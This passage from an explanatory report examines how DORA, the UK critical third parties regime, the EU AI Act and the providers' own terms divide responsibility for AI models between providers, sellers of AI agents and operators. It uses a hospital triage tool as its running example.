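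These terms are close to what the hospital would want. The audit right is still hard to use on a model, because a bank's auditors can learn more from inspecting a data centre than from inspecting a set of weights. DORA lets the parties agree on another form of assurance where an audit would put the supplier's other customers at risk. Banks can also share audits, as nuclear plants share surveys.

DORA also lets European authorities oversee critical suppliers directly. They can demand information, inspect premises and penalize a supplier that obstructs them. They cannot fine a supplier for rejecting their recommendations, but they can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the service.

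The authorities designated the first 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced. Their starting point for the selection was the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list includes large cloud companies, data centres, network operators and suppliers of specialised financial technology. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them.

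### Britain's critical third parties

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly. The Treasury designated the first four in July 2026, all cloud and technology companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, as The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reported.

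Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine or on the first European list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to AI models, but the British authorities designated them as cloud and technology suppliers. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. After the July designations, the committee said the government might need to consider specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

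British financial firms already depend heavily on outside AI, which reaches 53% of their high-materiality systems according to a Bank of England and FCA survey (cited in Wraight, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many firms use the same model, which a regulator would need to know to judge whether a single provider's failure could spread.

Even if a model provider were designated, oversight would cover only part of what its customers need. It covers the resilience of services that matter to the whole financial system, not the supplier's wider business, as National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* explains. Regulators designed these regimes mainly to deal with disruption, but a model's answers can get worse while the service stays online, as happened when a routing fault at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025. A similar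 fault could affect a bank's fraud checks without causing an outage that the bank would report. The British rules do cover how a designated supplier manages changes, and regulators could build on that to examine model updates.

### Written agreements under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws written for AI. It defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, and a "deployer" as whoever uses the system. A hospital that builds its own sorting tool on a purchased model can therefore be the provider of that tool, even though it did not train the model.

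Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which include emergency patient triage systems. Lawyers could argue about whether a tool that sorts ordinary messages is a triage system of this kind. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component for it to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act, but trade secrets remain protected.

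The requirement does not apply to suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they are publishing a general-purpose AI model. The volunteer who publishes a free program for removing names from messages therefore owes the hospital no agreement, but a company that publishes a language model under the same licence does owe one. It is unclear how the hospital would obtain this agreement, because anybody can download the weights without contacting the company.

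An operator also becomes the provider of an AI system it bought if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a product's terms can therefore remove help that the new provider was counting on, although the separate requirement for a written agreement with component suppliers remains.

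### Information for those who build on a model

Article 53 covers general-purpose models whether or not anyone uses them for something high-risk. The provider must give companies that want to build on its model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum information required. The table compares that list with the contents of a component safety case that Barrett and colleagues proposed after the RobotCorp trial.

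| Component safety case | Nearest item in Annex XII | What the hospital still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use for each safety claim | The tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can be part of, and the acceptable use policy | The languages, instructions and types of message for which a test result holds |
| Failure analysis | None beyond the general duty to explain limits | How often the model misses urgent messages, and which ones |
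| Data for designing safeguards | Input and output formats, maximum input size, and how the model connects to other software | How well the model gets errors past a check |
| Identified configuration | Release date, relevant software versions, architecture and number of parameters | A fingerprint of the tested version and a list of the safeguards in use |

Annex XII also requires information on the type and origin of the training data, which the hospital might use to judge whether the model has seen many messages from patients. But a builder could receive everything the annex lists and still have no safety claim to use in its own argument. The provider must record the results of its evaluations, which a customer would want as evidence, in a separate set of documents. Only regulators have a right to request those.

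The Act requires more disclosure from the provider of a high-risk system than from the provider of the model it is built on. Under Article 13, the system's provider must give its users instructions that state the tested level of accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. A company that sells a triage tool must therefore give a hospital roughly the information that the model provider need not give the company, so the company has to produce those figures itself.

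Providers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also promised to answer reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days. Builders should use this to ask about test conditions. Open models are partly exempt from Article 53, so builders may not get Annex XII documents for an open model unless it belongs to the most capable class, those with "systemic risk". But builders do get the model's weights and can test them as much as they like.

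Changing a model can turn a customer into a model provider, but only after a very large change. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. Where the customer cannot find out that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model of 100 billion parameters on 3,000 messages of 1,000 tokens each. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes

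6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸

operations, nearly two million times below the threshold. The hospital doesn't become a model provider, which is sensible, since it could hardly document a model that someone else trained. But it may still have to repeat its safety tests after a change that has no effect on its legal status.

### Which duties apply when

Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the article in August 2026.

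The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25. For the uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Until 2 December 2027, a company building a triage tool has a legal claim to the Annex XII information but not to the written agreement under Article 25, and it must negotiate for anything beyond that information.

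### What a seller of AI agents can promise

The hospital might never deal with the model provider. It could buy an AI agent to read messages, book appointments and update records from a software company that uses another company's model. A commentary published by the legal website Mondaq describes the arguments such sellers make when a customer asks for guarantees. They say that they buy the model on standard terms they cannot negotiate, don't know when the provider will retune, restrict or retire it, and cannot see its training data or test every answer it might give. They also argue that if they guaranteed the agent's performance and the model then changed, they would owe the customer money that they could not recover from the provider.

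Software companies made a similar argument when they began to rent computing from cloud companies. Some said a cloud outage was like a power cut, and wanted to exclude outages from their service-level commitments or to pay customers only what they recovered from the cloud company. Customers refused, because the seller had chosen the cloud company, had a contract with it and charged for the combined service. Sellers covered the risk with backup systems, recovery plans, insurance or higher prices. Customers moved their critical work to the cloud only as these controls improved.

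The commentary accepts that the comparison has limits. Cloud customers worried mainly about outages and security, and the seller still wrote the program that did the work. In an AI agent, the model supplies the judgement. An agent that handles complaints might decide who receives a refund, and if the provider retunes the model, the agent stays online but may decide differently. A second data centre protects against an outage but not against this change, because it would run the same retuned model.

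A seller can still make narrower promises. It can promise that the agent will follow an agreed workflow, stay within spending limits and hand certain cases to a person, since its own software enforces all three. It can agree to measured targets, such as how often the agent reaches the right outcome. It can also promise that if the model changes, it will give prompt notice, test the new version and let the customer suspend the agent until the customer approves the results. If the new version fails, the contract can let the customer leave with a refund and help moving its work elsewhere.

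A seller cannot promise that the provider will never change the model, but the hospital could ask it to promise to run the weekly checks, repeat the test on 2,995 urgent messages after any change, and switch to ranking mode if the new version misses any of them. The seller can do all this without a promise from the provider. For facts that only the provider knows, the commentary suggests that a customer with an important application seek rights directly against the provider as well as the seller, though it concedes that this may not always be feasible.

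### The terms of two large providers

A customer that buys directly from a provider usually gets standard terms as well. The table compares the terms and policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had published for business customers by the end of 2025. Both companies revise them, and large customers can sometimes negotiate different terms.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Effect on the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
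| Warranties | The service will match its documentation in all material respects. OpenAI does not promise accurate answers. | Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not promise accurate answers. | No promised miss rate from either company |
| Liability | In general, no more than the customer's fees for the previous 12 months | In general, the same limit | Compensation tied to a small bill |
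| Notice of change | Advance notice before it retires a model, six months in the case of GPT-5 | At least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model | Time to replace a retired model, but no promise of notice when a filter or the serving software changes |
| High-risk use | No automated high-stakes decisions in medicine and other sensitive areas without human review | A qualified professional must review health-care advice and decisions that directly affect consumers. | A possible breach if messages wait in the routine queue before anyone reads them |

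As written, OpenAI's warranty is the stronger of the two, but its value depends on what the documentation contains. If OpenAI documented a miss rate of 1 in 200 for urgent messages, the warranty would arguably cover that figure. This gives a provider a commercial reason to keep its documentation vague, and the hospital a reason to ask for a specific figure in the contract.

The liability limit is tiny for a light user. At the GPT-6.2 Sol prices used earlier, the hospital would pay about $2,600 a year to sort 1,000 messages a day, so it could recover roughly that much at most. A single claim over a missed heart attack could cost hundreds of times as much. The limit therefore gives the provider almost no financial reason to prevent misses at this hospital, though the provider may have other reasons, such as protecting its reputation.

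A contract between a hospital and a provider doesn't limit what an injured patient can claim. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. Neither can exclude this liability to the patient by contract. The patient still has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, which may be difficult when a model occasionally misses a message by chance.

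The hospital should review the high-risk clauses before it signs anything. It wants the model to decide which messages can wait, and nobody checks that decision for some hours. A provider may or may not count the nurses' later reading as human review. The hospital should get the provider's answer in writing, because a customer that breaches the usage policy could lose both the service and any claim under the warranty.

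### Who should carry the duty?

One argument for putting the duty on the model provider is that only the provider can keep a version fixed, announce a change or look inside the model's training, and it can correct a fault once for every customer. Customers also waste effort by working separately. If a hospital reads 150,000 messages at 40 an hour to find 2,995 urgent ones, it needs 3,750 nurse-hours. Two hundred hospitals would need 750,000, partly to discover weaknesses that the provider already knows about. Providers also have the money to pay for mistakes, and might test more carefully if they had to pay.

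Those who would leave the duty with the operator can point out that the provider knows little about each use. It does not know that this hospital counts an infant's fever as urgent, how many nurses work at night or whether anyone maintains the keyword filter. The operator chose to use a model for this task and can stop. If providers had to pay for every missed message, they would probably forbid medical uses or charge far more for them, and small hospitals would lose a useful tool. A hospital that could pass on the cost of its misses would also have less reason to pay for a backstop.

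Neither arrangement deals well with a supplier that everybody shares. Even if 50 banks each have a sensible contract and a tested exit plan, they will all turn to the same few substitutes if they lose the same provider on the same morning. No bank can foresee this from its own contracts. In setting out its approach to designation, HM Treasury (2024) cites the 2021 conclusion of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that growing reliance on a few suppliers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly. A regulator can also demand evidence a provider would not give to a customer worth $2,600 a year, and can protect trade secrets while examining them.

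Central oversight also has drawbacks. Regulators must compete with developers' high pay to hire staff who understand frontier models. Customers may become less careful once an official body oversees providers, which is presumably why the FCA stresses that firms remain responsible for their own suppliers. If every hospital relied on one inspector's verdict, a mistake by that inspector would be a common-cause failure.

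It would be better to give each duty to whoever can make the claim true. The operator should be responsible for the local miss rate, the staffing and the backstop. The provider should be responsible for the identity of the version, notice of changes and the accuracy of its published test results, none of which requires it to predict how customers will use the model. Regulators should step in where many operators depend on one provider. Current law falls well short of this. It places most of the duty on the operator and the seller of the finished product, and the model provider must give its customers a description of the model but not the evidence behind its safety claims.

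A single hospital is unlikely to win the missing terms, but purchasers acting together have a better chance. The EU AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. NHS England already tells hospitals to secure audit and change rights in their contracts for note-taking tools. If it put those rights into one standard contract, along with a duty on the seller to obtain notice of model changes from the model provider, a provider that refused to give notice would risk losing the business of the whole health service.
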